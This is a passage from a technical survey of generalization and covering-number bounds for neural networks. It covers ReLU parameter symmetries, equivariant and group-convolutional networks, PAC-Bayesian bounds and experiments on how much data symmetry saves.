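Deng, Shen and Xiong fix this problem by combining reordering with rescaling in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Suppose a neuron has $k$ incoming parameters, counting its bias, all between $-B$ and $B$. They multiply these parameters by the factor that brings the largest in absolute value to $B$ or $-B$, and divide the outgoing weights by the same factor. The factor is at least 1, so the outgoing weights don't grow and stay within their limits.

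In a deep network, we rescale the hidden layers in order, starting with the first. The outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so we scale them up again when we reach that layer. Afterwards, every hidden neuron has at least one incoming parameter equal to $B$ or $-B$, unless all its incoming parameters are zero.

For a neuron with one input, the possible weights and biases form a square, and this procedure moves every point except the centre to the edge. If each parameter has 1,000 grid values, the number of settings to list falls from a million to about 4,000. For a neuron with $k$ incoming parameters, the possible values form a $k$-dimensional cube with $2k$ faces, each of dimension $k-1$.

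If the network has $H$ units that we can rescale independently, the cover needs only $S-H$ dimensions. For fully connected ReLU networks with $d_0$ inputs of size at most 1, and $B\ge1$, Deng and colleagues obtain

$$N(\varepsilon)\le\frac1P\left(\frac C\varepsilon\right)^{S-H},\qquad C=12L(2B)^{L+1}d_0d_1\cdots d_{L-1},$$

for every ε up to $2B$.

In a convolutional layer, the units are whole channels. A layer with 32 filters has 25,088 outputs on a 28-by-28 image, but it contributes only 32 to $H$ and $32!$ to $P$, because all the outputs in a channel share a filter.

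Residual networks add the input of a block of layers to its output. If we rescale or reorder the block's output channels, we must rescale or reorder its input channels in the same way. Only the channels inside the block can be rescaled or reordered independently, so the output channels add nothing to $H$ or $P$.

### Counting the orderings

After the rescaling step, reordering the neurons maps the grid onto itself, so we can group the grid points into orbits and keep one centre from each. By Burnside's lemma, the number of orbits equals the number of grid points that a reordering leaves in place, averaged over all reorderings.

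Suppose there are two neurons, each with $M$ possible settings of its incoming parameters. Leaving the neurons alone fixes all $M^2$ pairs, and swapping them fixes the $M$ pairs in which both neurons have the same setting. That makes $(M^2+M)/2$ orbits. For $d$ neurons the formula is

$$\frac{M(M+1)\cdots(M+d-1)}{d!}.$$

In the full network, reordering the hidden neurons also moves their outgoing weights. This can only reduce the number of fixed points, so the formula still gives an upper bound.

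The last section used the same expression to count unordered points in small cubes, where the reduction was far below $n!$ because many points had to share a cube. Neurons rarely coincide, because each has several parameters. With 10 inputs and only 10 grid values per parameter, a neuron already has $M = 10^{11}$ settings, and the number of orbits for 128 neurons exceeds $M^{128}/128!$ by less than one part in a million. Symmetry therefore reduces the count by almost the full $n!$ at practical values of ε.

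### Whether other symmetries exist

Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and rescaling are the only quasianalytic symmetries. Such a symmetry is a map that takes every parameter setting to one with the same network function. Quasianalytic means that the map is smooth and that its Taylor series at any one point determines it completely. Every such map consists of one fixed reordering followed by a rescaling whose factors may depend on the parameters.

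Individual parameter settings can still have more freedom. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, we can change its incoming weights in any way without affecting the network's output. But no quasianalytic map extends this freedom to all parameter settings.

Other activation functions have different symmetries. With tanh, flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh is odd. Rescaling is generally not a symmetry for piecewise-linear functions with two or more bends, because it changes the distance between the bends in input space. For fully connected networks with such activations, Deng and colleagues prove a bound with exponent $S$ and the factor $1/P$. They recover the exponent $S-H$ if every neuron's input stays close to a single bend.

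### Lower bounds

The classification of symmetries does not rule out a smaller cover that uses some other idea. A lower bound does. For fixed fully connected, convolutional and residual architectures with at least two units in every hidden layer, Deng and colleagues prove that

$$N(\varepsilon)\ge\left(\frac c\varepsilon\right)^{S-H},$$

where $c$ depends on the architecture, the weight limit and the input region but not on ε. The exponent $S-H$ is therefore exact. The theorem of Ou and Bölcskei describes the effect of width and depth much better, but its constants are too loose to distinguish $S$ from $S-H$.

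The proof fixes one bias for each rescalable unit, which leaves $S-H$ parameters. It then finds values for them at which small changes to the different parameters affect the function in linearly independent ways. A grid of parameter values around that point produces functions that are pairwise more than 2ε apart, so an ε-cover must have a different centre for each one.

The proof of independence uses inputs where exactly one ReLU switches on. The derivatives with respect to that neuron's incoming parameters jump there, while the contributions of other neurons in the same or later layers vary continuously. If some combination of the derivatives were zero at every input, its jump would be zero too. Applying this to enough such inputs, layer by layer, shows that every coefficient in the combination is zero.

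Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, reach the same number for fully connected networks by studying functional dimension, the largest number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. They prove that this dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two.

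Deng and colleagues also measured this dimension numerically in nine small networks, with five random parameter draws for each. They adjusted the parameters so that every unit switched on and off within the sample. The measured dimension was exactly $S-H$ in every ReLU network. For example, it was 2,705 in a fully connected network with 2,817 parameters and 112 hidden neurons. It was the full 2,817 when the activation function instead clipped values to the range from −1 to 1 and the inputs crossed both limits.

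### Generic identifiability

These local measurements cannot detect $P$, because reordering the hidden neurons moves the parameters to a distant setting. Whether $P$ is the right divisor depends on how many distant settings compute the same function.

Deng and colleagues call an architecture generically identifiable if, for almost every setting where the function can change in $S-H$ independent ways, any other such setting that computes the same function differs from it only by reordering and rescaling.

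Under this condition, almost every function occurs exactly $P$ times after we remove the effect of rescaling. The volume of the set of functions is then the volume of the parameter set, suitably weighted, divided by $P$. For small enough ε, this gives a lower bound of the form

$$N(\varepsilon)\ge\frac{c'}{P}\,\varepsilon^{-(S-H)}.$$

Without the condition, each function might occur many more than $P$ times, and a cover might be correspondingly smaller. If each function has at most $q$ settings that reordering and rescaling cannot turn into one another, the lower bound is smaller by a factor of $q$. Even with the condition, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ, so the theorem does not give the exact covering number.

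Networks with one hidden layer satisfy the condition, but it is an open problem which deep networks do. Grillo and Montúfar show that every fully connected architecture with input and hidden widths of at least two has an open set of identifiable settings, but an open set may be only a small part of the parameter space. They also construct an open set of settings with a further continuous redundancy, even though no smaller version of the same architecture could compute the functions these settings compute. The definition of generic identifiability excludes such settings because the function can change in fewer than $S-H$ independent ways there, but it doesn't exclude isolated settings that happen to compute the same function.

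More parameter settings become indistinguishable if we compare functions only on the training inputs. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) examines when finitely many inputs are enough to recover the parameters, up to reordering and rescaling. When the inputs are not enough, a cover in the sample distance could be even smaller. Deng and colleagues leave such bounds to future work.

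### How much the entropy falls

For 128 hidden neurons, $128!$ is about $3.9\times10^{215}$. Shen compares this with the number of atoms in the universe, at most about $10^{82}$. But the entropy falls by only $\ln(128!)\approx 496$.

The table applies both reductions to the grid cover from the section on bounded weights, with $B=1$ and ε = 0.01. Entropies use natural logarithms. The convolutional network has 32 filters and averages each channel over all positions before a linear output.

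| Network | Parameters | Entropy without symmetry | Saved by reordering | Saved by rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, one hidden layer of 128 | 385 | 6,140 | 496 (8.1%) | 1,863 (30%) |
| 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 | 1,537 | 24,500 | 496 (2.0%) | 1,645 (6.7%) |
| Grey image, one layer of 3-by-3 filters | 353 | 4,160 | 82 (2.0%) | 281 (6.8%) |
| 10 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 | 31,501 | 961,000 | 1,455 (0.15%) | 10,300 (1.1%) |
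| 1,000 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,000 | 10 million | 840 million | 59,100 (0.007%) | 763,000 (0.09%) |

For the five-layer network with 31,501 parameters, the two symmetries together reduce the number of examples needed for a square-root term of 0.1 from about 48.0 million to 47.5 million.

The widest network's entropy is so large mostly because the bound allows for errors to grow through eleven layers of weights. The part that depends on ε, $(S-H)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, is only about 46 million, and $\log P$ is 0.13% of even that part.

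Rescaling removes one parameter per unit, so the fraction of parameters it removes, $H/S$, depends on how many incoming parameters each unit has. This fraction is about one third for a single hidden layer with one input, and about $1/(W+1)$ for a deep network of constant width $W$. It is therefore largest for shallow or narrow networks and for convolutions with small filters and few input channels.

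Treating reorderings of neurons as equivalent lowers the bound on the log covering number by roughly $\log W$ per neuron in a wide layer. But each neuron has about $W$ parameters, and in a deep network each parameter adds about $L\log W$ to the bound because errors grow with depth. Reordering therefore lowers the bound by a fraction of at most about $1/(LW)$, which is small in a wide, deep network however large $P$ is.

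### Excess risk

The excess risk is the expected loss of the network with the lowest training loss, minus the lowest expected loss in the class. For losses between 0 and 1 that change by at most as much as the prediction, and $B=1$, Deng and colleagues bound its average by

$$\frac{48}{\sqrt m}\left(\sqrt{(S-H)\log C-\log P}+\sqrt{S-H}\right).$$

Both symmetries reduce this bound, but it still falls as $1/\sqrt m$. Under an additional condition on the variance of the loss, the bound falls as $\log m/m$ instead. Without further assumptions, no method can improve on the rate $1/\sqrt m$ in the first case or $1/m$ in the second.

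The reduction from $S$ to $S-H$ also reflects how hard the learning problem is. Suppose the data come from a network in the class, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. As the number of examples grows, the worst-case squared error of any method is at least about

$$\frac{\sigma^2(S-H)}{m}.$$

Least squares comes within a factor of order $\log m$ of this, so for a fixed architecture the number of quantities to estimate is $S-H$, not $S$.

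The constants are far apart, though. For the network with 10 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, $S-H$ is 1,409. With $\sigma=1$, the lower limit falls to 0.1 at about 14,000 examples, while the upper bound for least squares, restricted to functions with values between −1 and 1, falls to 0.1 at about 30 million. The lower limit holds only as $m$ tends to infinity, so neither number is an estimate of how many examples this network needs in practice.

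Because these covers use the uniform norm, they also apply to adversarial training, where the loss on an example is the largest loss over small changes to its input. If two networks differ by at most ε at every input, their largest losses also differ by at most ε. A cover in the sample distance doesn't guarantee this, because two functions that agree on the training inputs may disagree on nearby inputs.

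### Training and averaging

Shen suggests that reordering may help explain why wide networks are easy to train. Each good setting of the weights has up to $P$ reordered copies, so a random starting point has up to $P$ times the chance of landing near one. But the chance of landing near any particular copy is tiny. If "near" means within 0.1 in every parameter, and the starting values are uniform between −1 and 1, the chance is at most $10^{-1537}$ for the network with 1,537 parameters. Multiplying by $128!$ raises this bound to only about $10^{-1321}$.

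Reordering matters much more when averaging the weights of separately trained networks. Deng and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks made by simply averaging each pair's weights classified 17% of the test images correctly. When they first reordered the channels to bring the two sets of weights as close together as possible, accuracy rose to 44%, and rescaling the channels as well raised it to 46%. Rescaling without reordering gave only 18%, although rescaling saves more entropy than reordering in every row of the table.

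## Group-convolutional networks with bounded filter norms

As the group of input symmetries grows, a norm-based bound can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on which norms we hold fixed. This is clearest for networks with one hidden layer, because Behboodi and Cesa prove upper and lower bounds of the same order for them.

### The network and its bound

As in the group-convolutional networks described earlier, the input assigns one or more numbers (its channels) to each element of a finite group $G$. A filter $w$ has one weight for each group element and input channel. With a single input channel, the hidden layer computes

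$$y(g)=\sum_{h\in G}w(g^{-1}h)\,x(h)$$

for every $g$ and then applies ReLU. If the group consists of shifts, this is ordinary convolution with a filter as large as the image, where pixels that leave one side return on the other. The network has several such filters. It averages each filter's outputs over the group and combines the averages linearly with weights $u$.

Let the inputs have length at most $b$, the vector $u$ length at most $M_1$, and all the filter weights together length at most $M_2$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every such network satisfies

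$$R(f)\le R_m(f)+\frac{2bM_1M_2}{\sqrt m}+4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For $bM_1M_2=10$, δ = 0.01 and 40,000 examples, the main term is 0.1 and the last term is 0.07. The bound contains neither the order of the group nor the number of filters.

### The proof

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity without using a cover. For given random signs, the best $u$ points in the direction of the signed sum of the pooled outputs. We can therefore replace $u$ with the factor $M_1$ and bound only the length of that sum.

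Pooling averages over $|G|$ positions. The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, so it is enough to bound the length at each position. At each position, the hidden layer applies its filters to a reordered copy of the input, which has the same length as the original.

For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so we can take each filter's length outside the ReLU. The squares of these lengths add up to at most $M_2^2$, so together the filters contribute at most $M_2$ times the worst case for a single filter of length 1. A contraction lemma then removes the ReLU, leaving a linear function. The signed sum of $m$ inputs has root-mean-square length at most $b\sqrt m$, so the Rademacher complexity is at most $bM_1M_2/\sqrt m$, half the bound in the general theorem.

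One step of the proof applies the contraction lemma to a square, but the lemma requires an increasing function. Treating positive and negative sums separately fixes this and loosens the bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$.

### Why the group size cancels

We can also write the hidden layer as one matrix. For a group of order 2 and the filter $(3, 4)$, the matrix has rows $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$. The filter has Euclidean norm 5, and the matrix has Frobenius norm $5\sqrt2$ because each weight occurs twice. Averaging gives each of the two hidden units an output weight of $u/2$, so the vector of output weights has Euclidean norm $|u|/\sqrt2$. The product of the matrix norm and the output norm is therefore $5|u|$, which equals the filter norm times $|u|$.

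In general, the matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{|G|}$ times that of the filters, and averaging divides the norm of the output weights by $\sqrt{|G|}$, so these factors cancel in the product of the two norms. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that this product is enough to bound the number of examples needed, up to logarithmic factors, for any Lipschitz activation that is zero at zero. Their theorem for ordinary networks therefore gives almost the same result.

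We can use the same cancellation to see what happens if we hold other norms fixed. In the table, the "per filter" output weights are the entries of $u$, and the "per hidden unit" output weights are those entries after the averaging step divides them among the $|G|$ positions.

| Norms held fixed as the group grows | Main term of the bound |
|---|---|
| Filters; output weights per filter | Unchanged |
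| Frobenius norm of the full matrix; output weights per filter | Falls as $1/\sqrt{\lvert G\rvert}$ |
| Spectral norm of the full matrix; output weights per filter (smooth activations) | Falls as $1/\sqrt{\lvert G\rvert}$ |
| Frobenius norm of the full matrix; output weights per hidden unit | Unchanged |
| Filters; output weights per hidden unit | Grows as $\sqrt{\lvert G\rvert}$ |

The improvement in the second row comes only from rescaling, since fixing the Frobenius norm of a larger matrix forces the filters to have smaller norms. Using the spectral norm can give a real improvement.

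### The spectral norm

Vardi and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network's weight matrices have bounded spectral norm but are otherwise arbitrary, the number of inputs it can label in every possible way, with a fixed margin, grows in proportion to its width when the input dimension is high enough. A limit on the spectral norm is therefore not enough to bound this number independently of width.

The cause is the kink in ReLU at zero. If each entry of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix is $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$ at random, the expected spectral norm stays below a constant that does not depend on $n$. Replacing each entry by its absolute value makes every entry $1/\sqrt n$ and raises the spectral norm to $\sqrt n$. A function with a kink at zero can have a similar effect on a layer's outputs.

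If the activation function is smooth enough, with Taylor coefficients that shrink quickly, a spectral limit does suffice at any width. The error function and certain smoothed versions of ReLU qualify. Behboodi and Cesa point out that for average pooling this replaces $M_1M_2$ with

$$\frac{M_1\,\|W\|_2}{\sqrt{|G|}},$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm of the full matrix. The $\sqrt{|G|}$ still comes from averaging, but the spectral norm doesn't necessarily contain a matching factor.

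For a single filter and input channel, $\|W\|_2$ lies between the filter's length and $\sqrt{|G|}$ times that length. It equals the filter's length when only one weight is non-zero, because the matrix then only reorders and rescales the input. In that case the new bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{|G|}$, which is 8 for a group of order 64. When all the weights are equal, $\|W\|_2$ is at its upper limit and the new bound is no smaller. The filter (3, 4), on a group of order 2, is close to this limit. Its matrix has spectral norm 7, and $7/\sqrt2$ is about 4.95, compared with a filter length of 5.

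### Inputs that the group leaves unchanged

Filters with equal weights also show that the original bound has the right order. Behboodi and Cesa prove that, with ReLU and average pooling, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times $bM_1M_2/\sqrt m$ for some data distributions. Their proof seems to lose a factor of $\sqrt{|G|}$ when it substitutes these filters, but a simpler example avoids the problem.

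Let every training input equal $b/\sqrt{|G|}$ at every group element, and let the filter equal $M_2/\sqrt{|G|}$ everywhere. Every hidden unit then outputs $bM_2$, and the network outputs $bM_1M_2$ or its negative, depending on the sign of $u$. Choosing the sign that agrees with the majority of the random signs gives a Rademacher complexity of at least $bM_1M_2/\sqrt{2m}$. The group leaves these inputs unchanged, so invariance does not restrict the network's outputs on them.

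This lower bound applies to the Rademacher complexity of the predictions, which grows as the predictions get larger. With a bounded loss, large predictions need not make learning harder. Vardi and colleagues give the example of linear functions with weight vectors of length at most $B$. Reducing their Rademacher complexity to $\varepsilon$ takes about $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ examples, while their fat-shattering dimension is at most about the input dimension. The usual examples for proving lower bounds on the fat-shattering dimension do not work for equivariant networks, because those networks can produce only labellings that respect the symmetry.

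Behboodi and Cesa's bound for networks with $L$ hidden layers and pooling only at the end contains the additional factor $|G|^{(L-1)/2}$. For three hidden layers and a group of order 64, this factor is 64. They suggest that another technique could reduce it to $(L-1)\log|G|$. The example with constant inputs and filters rules out this reduction for the same class of networks, because each layer before the last in that example multiplies the signal's norm by $\sqrt{|G|}$ times the layer's filter norm.

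### Max pooling and a cover

If the network takes the maximum over the group instead of the average, the proof above no longer works, and Behboodi and Cesa use covering numbers. Changing a filter changes the maximum by no more than the largest change at any group element. A cover of the linear functions $w\cdot x$ on all $m|G|$ transformed training inputs is therefore enough. For one filter, Zhang's theorem on linear functions gives

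$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le\left(\frac{36\,bM_2}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\log\left(2\Big(\frac{4bM_2}{\varepsilon}+2\Big)m|G|+1\right).$$

The bound now grows with the size of the group, but only through the logarithm. With 10,000 examples and $bM_2/\varepsilon=10$, raising $|G|$ from 4 to 64 increases the entropy bound by 18%. For $c$ filters, the proof covers each one separately, which multiplies the bound on the gap by about $\sqrt c$. Behboodi and Cesa believe these extra factors come from the method of proof. A direct argument removes the dependence on $c$, but adds a term that depends on the data and makes the bound loose for large samples.

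### Weight sharing without equivariance

To separate weight sharing from equivariance, Behboodi and Cesa let each row of the full matrix use the filter's weights in any fixed pattern. Their bound keeps the same form, but $M_2$ now limits the norm of the rows, taken over all filters and input channels together. If every row contains each weight exactly once, in any order, its norm equals that of the filter and the bound is unchanged.

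With three group elements and weights $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$, the matrix of a cyclic convolution has rows $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$, $(w_3,w_1,w_2)$ and $(w_2,w_3,w_1)$. Shuffling the entries within any row breaks equivariance but doesn't change the bound. The bound also stays the same if all three rows equal $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$. Every position then has the same output, so averaging has no effect and the filter becomes a single ordinary ReLU neuron. An invariant network therefore has the same guarantee as an ordinary network with one neuron per filter and the same weights.

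Some sharing patterns can increase the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{|G|}$. For example, if every weight multiplies the same input, each row has only one non-zero entry, $w_1+w_2+w_3$. For the filter (1, 1, 1), this entry is 3, while the filter's Euclidean norm is $\sqrt3$.

These comparisons assume equal norms and no symmetry in the data. When the task is symmetric, an invariant network may fit the training data with smaller weights. In Behboodi and Cesa's experiments, networks with larger groups tended to have smaller norm products.

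### Local filters

Small filters improve the bound even at equal norm. If each input coordinate lies in at most $O$ of the $|G|$ patches that a filter covers, Behboodi and Cesa prove that the main term becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{O}{|G|}}\;\frac{bM_1M_2}{\sqrt m}.$$

The squared lengths of all the patches add up to at most $Ob^2$, so the average patch has squared length at most $Ob^2/|G|$. For a 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 image with wrap-around, $O=9$ and $|G|=784$, so the main term falls by a factor of 28/3 and the number of examples needed for a given main term falls by a factor of 87. Networks that share weights in other patterns on the same patches get the same reduction, so it comes from locality and does not require equivariance.

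The result also explains why the spectral bound was so favorable for filters with one non-zero weight. The same factor of $\sqrt{|G|}$ can be obtained here for ReLU.

A filter that uses few frequencies cannot be very small. By the uncertainty principle, a filter with $B$ non-zero frequencies has at least $|G|/B$ non-zero weights. With $|G|=64$ and $B=4$, it has at least 16, so locality can at most halve the main term.

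### PAC-Bayesian bounds

In *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks*, Behboodi, Cesa and Cohen (2022) apply the PAC-Bayesian approach to deep equivariant networks. This approach compares a distribution over trained networks with a reference distribution.

They split each layer's signals into irreducible representations, the smallest parts that the group transforms separately. For rotations of the plane, these parts correspond to frequencies, and each non-zero frequency has a pair of coefficients that the group rotates together. An equivariant layer cannot mix different irreducible representations. For a pair of coefficients, the layer's matrix must have the form

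$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-c\\c&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block multiplies the squared length of every vector by $a^2+c^2$, but its squared Frobenius norm is twice that, $2(a^2+c^2)$. The new bound therefore divides each block's squared Frobenius norm by the dimension of the representation, which is 2 here. The bound still contains the product of the spectral norms of all the layers.

The group also affects how often each representation occurs. Suppose a layer has width 120 and all its representations are two-dimensional. If five distinct representations occur equally often, each occurs 12 times; with ten, each occurs six times. If every layer is like this, going from five to ten halves one factor of the bound, ignoring logarithms. Larger groups have more distinct representations, so their bound can be smaller at a fixed width.

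Behboodi, Cesa and Cohen also apply an earlier PAC-Bayesian bound for ordinary networks directly to the equivariant ones. On their synthetic data, the new bound tracks how the measured generalization gap changes with the group, and the earlier bound does not. But the new bound is larger than the earlier one, and it does not fall with more training data as it should. The new bound may therefore help to compare architectures trained on the same data, but it gives no useful guarantee. In their later Rademacher analysis of networks with one hidden layer, Behboodi and Cesa find that working with frequencies does not improve the bound, because the factors of $|G|$ cancel again.

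Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, do not restrict the architecture. They start from McAllester's bound, in which the average loss exceeds the average training loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)+\log m+2}{2m-1}},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen distribution from the reference distribution. They then turn every function into an equivariant one by averaging over the group. Applying the same map to both distributions can never increase $D$.

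Suppose that $G$ is a finite group, that the reference distribution gives probability $1/|G|$ to each of $|G|$ transformed versions of a function, and that training selects one of them. Then $D=\log|G|$. Averaging uniformly over $G$ turns all the versions into the same function, so $D$ falls to 0. Dividing a covering number by $|G|$ would reduce its logarithm by the same amount, $\log|G|$, which is only 15.1 for reorderings of ten inputs. Other distributions can give a larger reduction in $D$ or none.

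Beck and Ochs also allow groups such as all translations of the plane, which have no uniform probability distribution, so they weight the average by how often each transformation occurs in the data. The data need not be symmetric and can, for example, lack images of upside-down cups full of water, but the correct answer must still be equivariant, apart from independent noise. They also assume that no transformation except the identity leaves any input unchanged, which excludes the constant inputs used in the lower bound above.

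### Barron functions

The bounds so far concern the gap between training and expected loss. Invariance can also make it easier to approximate the right answer. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions*, analyse both effects for functions that are averages over a probability distribution of neurons,

$$f(x)=\mathbb E\big[a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\big],$$

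where $b$ is now a neuron's bias. The Barron norm $\|f\|$ measures the size of the weights in such an average. If $f$ is invariant, a network with $k$ neurons, each averaged over the group, can approximate it with mean squared error at most

$$\frac{C\,\kappa\,\|f\|^2}{k},$$

where $C$ depends only on the activation function. The factor κ is at most 1, and without the averaging it is absent.

The proof draws $k$ neurons at random, so the error depends on the mean square of a single neuron's output. Averaging multiplies that mean square by some factor, and κ is the largest such factor over all inputs and permitted distributions, capped at 1. For reflection of the line, suppose the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.5)$ are equally likely. At $x=0.8$ they output 0.3 and 0, with mean square 0.045. Their average is 0.15, whose square is 0.0225, half the mean square, so κ is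 ½. If the neurons are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+2)$ instead, both output 2 at $x=0$, so averaging changes nothing there and κ is 1.

In the best examples, κ is about $1/|G|$, because at each input only one transformed copy of a neuron is active. Yang and Zhu also describe a case with κ of about $1/d!$ for reorderings of $d$ inputs, but it fails for $d>2$. It uses neurons that are active only in one small cell of the unit cube. A neuron depends on the input only through $w\cdot x+b$, so it can be active in just one small cell only if that cell is at a corner of the cube. With ten inputs, reordering takes a corner to at most 252 corners, so κ for such neurons is at least 1/252, far above $1/10!$.

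Yang and Zhu bound the estimation error, which comes from having finitely many examples, using a bound on the Rademacher complexity that does not depend on the group. In the proof, averaging over the group contributes a factor of $1/\sqrt{|G|}$, which cancels the factor of $\sqrt{|G|}$ from the sum over $m|G|$ transformed inputs. So in their theorem, symmetry reduces only the approximation error. They make no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, and they expect that suitable assumptions could reduce the estimation error as well.

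The gain in approximation is that the averaged network needs fewer free weights. A network with $k$ averaged neurons has $k|G|$ hidden units, and even when $\kappa=1/|G|$, its error bound only equals that of an ordinary network with $k|G|$ independent neurons. The ordinary network's additional weights do not increase its bound on the estimation error, because that bound depends on the norm and not on the width. They would increase a bound based on parameter count.

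## Experiments on how much data symmetry saves

The corrected bound from covering the inputs counts each example as $|G|$ examples, so it predicts that an invariant network needs far less data. Bounds from parameter counts or weight norms predict a saving only when invariance reduces the number of weights or their size. Most experiments change several of these quantities at once, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

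### Adding up 48 numbers

Sannai and colleagues tested their theorem on a regression problem. Each input is 48 independent standard normal numbers, and the target is their sum. They grouped the numbers into $n=2$, 4, 6 or 8 vectors of equal length and used a Deep Sets network, which ignores the order of the vectors. They trained each network on 60 examples, tested it on 10,000, and averaged the gap over five random seeds.

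They compared these averages with $1/\sqrt{n!\,m^{2/n}}$, the main term of their bound without its constant. At $m=60$, this term equals 0.091, 0.073, 0.019 and 0.003 for $n=2$, 4, 6 and 8. They report that the measured gaps lie below this curve and have the same slope.

Four points are weak evidence for a factorial. The curve isn't straight on a logarithmic scale, since it falls by a factor of 1.2 at the first step and 6.3 at the last. The unknown constant could also move it up or down. Sannai and colleagues did not vary the number of training examples or include a network without invariance, and they plotted only the mean over the seeds.

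The formula also uses the wrong dimension. In the theorem, the exponent depends on the number of input coordinates, which is 48 in all four cases. With 48 in the exponent, the printed main term falls by a factor of 142 from $n=2$ to $n=8$, instead of a factor of 31. The corrected rate falls by only 19%. The gap could fall faster than that without violating the upper bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect this.

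A smaller parameter count could also explain the result. The sum does not depend on the order of any of the 48 numbers, so as $n$ grows the task stays the same and only the network changes. The vectors get shorter, so the first layer with the Deep Sets pattern has fewer weights, 1,536 at $n=8$ compared with 6,144 at $n=2$. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of a smaller quotient space.

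### Counting examples as the group grows

A more direct test is to measure how many examples a network needs for groups of different sizes. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) did this with points in a ring-shaped region of the plane. A point at angle θ has label 1 if $\cos(n\theta)>0$ and 0 otherwise, which produces a pattern of $n$ petals. Rotating the plane by $1/n$ of a turn leaves the pattern unchanged, so the group has order $n$. Adly also flipped 5% of the labels at random.

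All the networks have two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons and 1,185 parameters. The invariant version averages the outputs for all $n$ rotated copies of the input, which adds no parameters. One control omits the averaging, a second omits it and adds weight decay, and a third averages over $n$ copies but rotates them in steps of 0.7 times the correct size.

Adly recorded the smallest training set on which at least three of five seeds reached 80% validation accuracy. The training set sizes doubled from 50 up to 6,400.

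More petals make the task harder, so even the invariant network needs more examples as $n$ grows. Adly therefore divided the number of examples the ordinary network needed by the number the invariant network needed. If symmetry saves a factor of $|G|$, this ratio is proportional to $n$, and its logarithm plotted against $\log n$ has slope 1.

| $n$ | Invariant | Ordinary | Wrong rotations | Ordinary ÷ invariant | Same ratio, second run |
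|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never | 16 | 2 |

The slope in the first run is 1.28, not far from the prediction. The second run used new seeds, at most 3,200 examples and a faster training routine. Its slope is only 0.47, because the ratio drops to 2 for the two largest groups. At $n=12$ the invariant network needed 1,600 examples, up from 400 in the first run, so the counts depend on both how well training works and how much information the data contain.

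Next to the estimate of 1.28, Adly lists an interval that allows for variation between seeds, but this interval comes from the second run. It runs from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. The slope also depends on the target accuracy, and in the second run it is 0.96 for a target of 70% and 0.14 for 85%. Another run, with more closely spaced sample sizes for $n=4$, 6 and 8, gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71.

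Adly chose the ratio after seeing the data and calls the study exploratory. The first run is consistent with a saving of $|G|$, but the runs together do not establish that saving, or even that the saving grows with the size of the group.

Covering the inputs also predicts how each network's data requirement should grow with $n$. The petals narrow in proportion to $1/n$, so the cells of a cover must shrink at the same rate. Covering the region then takes about $n^2$ cells, and covering its quotient space takes about $n$. The predicted slopes are therefore 2 for the ordinary network and 1 for the invariant one. The measured slopes are 1.90 and 0.62 in the first run, and 1.89 and 1.43 when calculated from the counts in the second. The ordinary network's slope is close to the prediction in both runs, so most of the uncertainty is about the invariant network.

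A parameter-count bound predicts almost no saving here, because both networks have 1,185 parameters. If the saving is real, a parameter count does not capture it, as Sannai and colleagues argued. The overall size of the weights doesn't seem to explain it either. In a small trial with $n=6$ and 400 examples, Adly set the weight decay so that the total weight norm was about 92% of the invariant network's. The network with weight decay still needed 800 examples at $n=6$, compared with 100 for the invariant one. However, a norm bound depends on each layer's norm and on the margins, which Adly does not report.

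The network with the wrong rotations needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the ordinary one for $n$ between 3 and 8. In the abstract, Adly supports the claim that it is worse than no constraint with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, but later concedes that this interval compares it with the correct invariant network. Its slope relative to the ordinary network is too uncertain to establish the claim, although the counts clearly support it.

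For $n=4$, this control averages over rotations of 0, 63, 126 and 189 degrees. These do not form a group, so the averaging does not make the output invariant, but it does blur the petals. For $n=12$, averaging $\cos(12\theta)$ over the twelve rotations shrinks it to about a tenth of its size. The control therefore shows the harm of averaging over badly chosen copies, whereas Adly's explanation is that it forces the network to be invariant under the wrong transformations.

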